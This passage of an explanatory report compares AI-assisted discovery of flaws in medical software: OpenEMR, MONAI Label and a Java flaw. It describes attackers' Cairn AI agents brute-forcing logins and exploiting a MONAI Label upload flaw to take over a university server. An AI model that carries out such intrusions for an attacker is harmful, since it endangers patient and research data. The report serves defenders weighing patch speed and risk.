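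Hospitals can also use CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities to decide which flaws to fix first. As of 30 November, it contained no OpenEMR flaws. Baines warns that organisations relying only on that list would have had no sign of the attacks. VulnCheck promotes its own list, so it has a reason to point out gaps in CISA's, but anyone can check this one.

### MONAI Label

Attackers were the first to find the flaw in MONAI Label, an open-source server program that research teams use to mark up medical scans and train imaging models. According to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon's security researchers came across a server on 10 September that an attacker had left open to the internet without a password. The server ran Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. Its history contained the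 attacker's instructions and the agents' results from a campaign of about 48 hours against universities in East Asia. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker has links to China, but did not tie the campaign to a named group or a government.

The attacker chose the targets, told the agents to take control of the servers, and let them choose the methods. Most of their attempts failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without success. On another server, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over more than six hours, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*.

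The third server ran MONAI Label. The agents found that its upload function let a stranger write files outside the intended folder, and they went from mapping the program to writing files in about 11 minutes. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, corrects a headline's claim that they had full control of the server after 11 minutes. They gained full control in a later session. Amazon suspects that they broke into a second university network in the same way but has not confirmed it. The known victim was a university server, not a hospital, and what the intruder could reach depended on which scans and other files were stored there.

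Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier advisory, fix or mention of it. The flaw has a critical severity score of 9.8, but that doesn't mean it was hard to find. MONAI Label requires no login unless its operator turns that feature on, its newest release at the time dated from 2024, and the project tells users not to put the server on the internet. The agents succeeded against MONAI Label but not against the password-protected server.

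Reports disagree about whether users can install a patch because they describe different days. MONAI Label's maintainers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October, so they must have known about the flaw by then. They published an advisory on 18 November. On 21 November, The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) correctly reported that there was no fixed version to install. Version 0.8.6, which contains the fix, came out on 22 November, according to the project's release notes as cited in the security company Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026). On 25 November the project released version 0.8.8, which closes two more critical flaws, so users should install that version or a later one.

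CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 23 November, about 11 weeks after the campaign began, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

For 34 of those days, the fix was in the public source code but not in any release. An attacker watching the code could have worked out the flaw from the fix. AI makes this kind of monitoring easier. In October, AISLE published research on how well language models can search open-source code changes for flaws that don't yet have a CVE identifier.

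### Java4Shell

An AI-found flaw in Java is relevant here only because hospitals depend on Java, which is general software. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI to find the flaw, which could let an attacker take over servers running Java, and that Oracle released a patch on 17 November. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that Oracle's notice credits two people at Calif by name. Otto calls the flaw critical, but Oracle scored it 8.1, which is high severity.

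CISA warned about the flaw the same evening. It told organisations to look for Java inside other companies' products as well as their own systems, starting with anything reachable from the internet.

The evidence about hospitals is weaker than the evidence about the flaw. Inquisitr took its account from the news site Quartz, which took it from interviews in The New York Times. The American Hospital Association said on 18 November, one day after the patch, that it knew of no harm to hospital operations. That was too early to rule out intrusions, because a careful intruder can stay hidden for weeks.

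### The cases side by side

The table treats the two sets of OpenEMR flaws separately, since only AISLE's are known to be AI discoveries.

| Case | Who found it, and AI's role | What was at risk | When the vendor knew | Patch | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMR, early 2026 | AISLE, with an AI analyser that read the source code | Patient records | From mid-January | Most on 11 February, the rest in March | None among those VulnCheck recorded in November |
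| OpenEMR, November 2026 | Unclear | Patient records and database passwords | By 26 October | 26 October | From 9 November, on decoys |
| MONAI Label | Attackers' AI agents, on targets a person chose | Control of the server and the files on it | By 19 October | 22 November | In September, before any patch |
| Java4Shell | Two researchers at Calif, with AI | Control of servers running Java | By 17 November | 17 November | No harm to US hospital operations known by 18 November |
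| Argon's finding | Google's Argon, with an unknown amount of human help | Sensitive personal information | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The flaws AISLE found were handled very differently from the MONAI Label flaw, mainly because of who found them first. AISLE reported its flaws privately, so the project could fix them before publication. Attackers used the MONAI Label flaw to get into a server before the maintainers knew about it. Google's finding is like AISLE's in that a defender found the flaw, but without a date for the patch, this is little evidence of how safe hospitals are.

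### Does AI favour defenders or attackers?

Defenders can search for flaws first, because a vendor can examine its code before customers install it. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that is fixed before release. OpenEMR has been checking new code with AISLE's analyser since early April. One defender's fix also works against every attacker, including those who would have found the flaw on their own.

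The advantage depends on how many of the flaws a search finds. AISLE found 38 in OpenEMR, and more than 100 others became public in November. If all of those were already in the code when AISLE searched, it found at most 28% of the flaws known today. The real share could be higher, because the project may have introduced some of the November flaws later. Still, one AI search isn't enough for a hospital to assume that a product is safe. Likewise, fixing the critical flaw that Argon found may leave many others in the vendor's software.

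An attacker who is willing to rob any hospital needs only one that is unpatched. Suppose 500 hospitals run the same product and each independently has a 99% chance of having installed the patch. The chance that all 500 have installed it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%, so the attacker will almost certainly find a target.

But an attacker's chance of success doesn't measure the amount of harm. In the same example, about five hospitals are exposed, compared with 500 if nobody had found and fixed the flaw, so patients at the other 495 are much better off. The saying is closer to the truth when one vendor hosts the data of many hospitals.

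Attackers also lose less when they fail. The person running Cairn lost little more than computing time when the agents spent 16 hours on a database and failed. Defenders, unlike attackers, have to check false alarms, get permission and avoid disturbing live systems. But clumsy attacks are easier to notice. A security team that watches its logs should spot 30,000 failed logins, though many small hospitals have nobody to watch the logs.

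Speed matters most after a patch comes out. In the OpenEMR case, 14 days passed between the patch and the first recorded attack. If 500 hospitals ran the software themselves and each had a 5% chance per day of installing the update, about 244 would still have been exposed when the attacks began. So far, AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than the installation of patches. Attackers, unlike hospitals, also don't have to wait for a safe time to act. One attacker took less than four minutes to steal the database password from a decoy server and plant files on it.

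Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily create proportionally more work for hospitals. A hospital running OpenEMR could protect itself against all eight flaws with one update. But many separate updates from many vendors would overwhelm a technology department, because each would need its own tests and restart.

AI seems to help defenders more than attackers when the vendor searches its own product and can install the patch for its customers. Attackers seem to benefit more when a product gets little attention and each user has to update it, as with MONAI Label. Suriq points out that research groups often start such servers themselves, outside the hospital's or university's regular patching. Many friendly researchers examine a well-known program like Java, so one of them is more likely to find a flaw before an attacker does.

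If that is right, giving the makers of small, neglected medical products early access to strong models would do more good than giving it to another large technology company.

### What the public cases leave out

The cases show that both defenders and attackers have used AI to find serious flaws in medical software. They don't show which side does so more often, because AISLE announces its findings to publicise its analyser, while attackers try to keep theirs hidden. Amazon learned about the MONAI Label attack only because the attacker forgot to put a password on a server, and more careful attackers would not appear in this comparison. AI-assisted attacks on medical software are therefore probably more common than the public record suggests.

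Failed attempts by both attackers and defenders mostly go unreported. Security companies rarely announce that their AI searched a hospital product for a month and found nothing. The Cairn logs are unusually valuable because they include failed attempts, but they cover only one attacker over two days.

OpenEMR, MONAI Label and Java also have public source code, unlike much hospital software. Most attackers can't read closed code, so a vendor that uses AI to search its own product should have a large advantage. None of these cases tests that. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own closed software may fix it in a routine update and never mention it.

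It is also hard to say how much AI changed the outcome. Nobody repeated AISLE's search with an equally well-funded human team, and attackers were exploiting flaws within days of publication long before they had AI agents. Baines describes the tools used against OpenEMR as "purpose-built (or AI-built)", so it is unclear whether AI had any part in the fastest attacks of the four cases.
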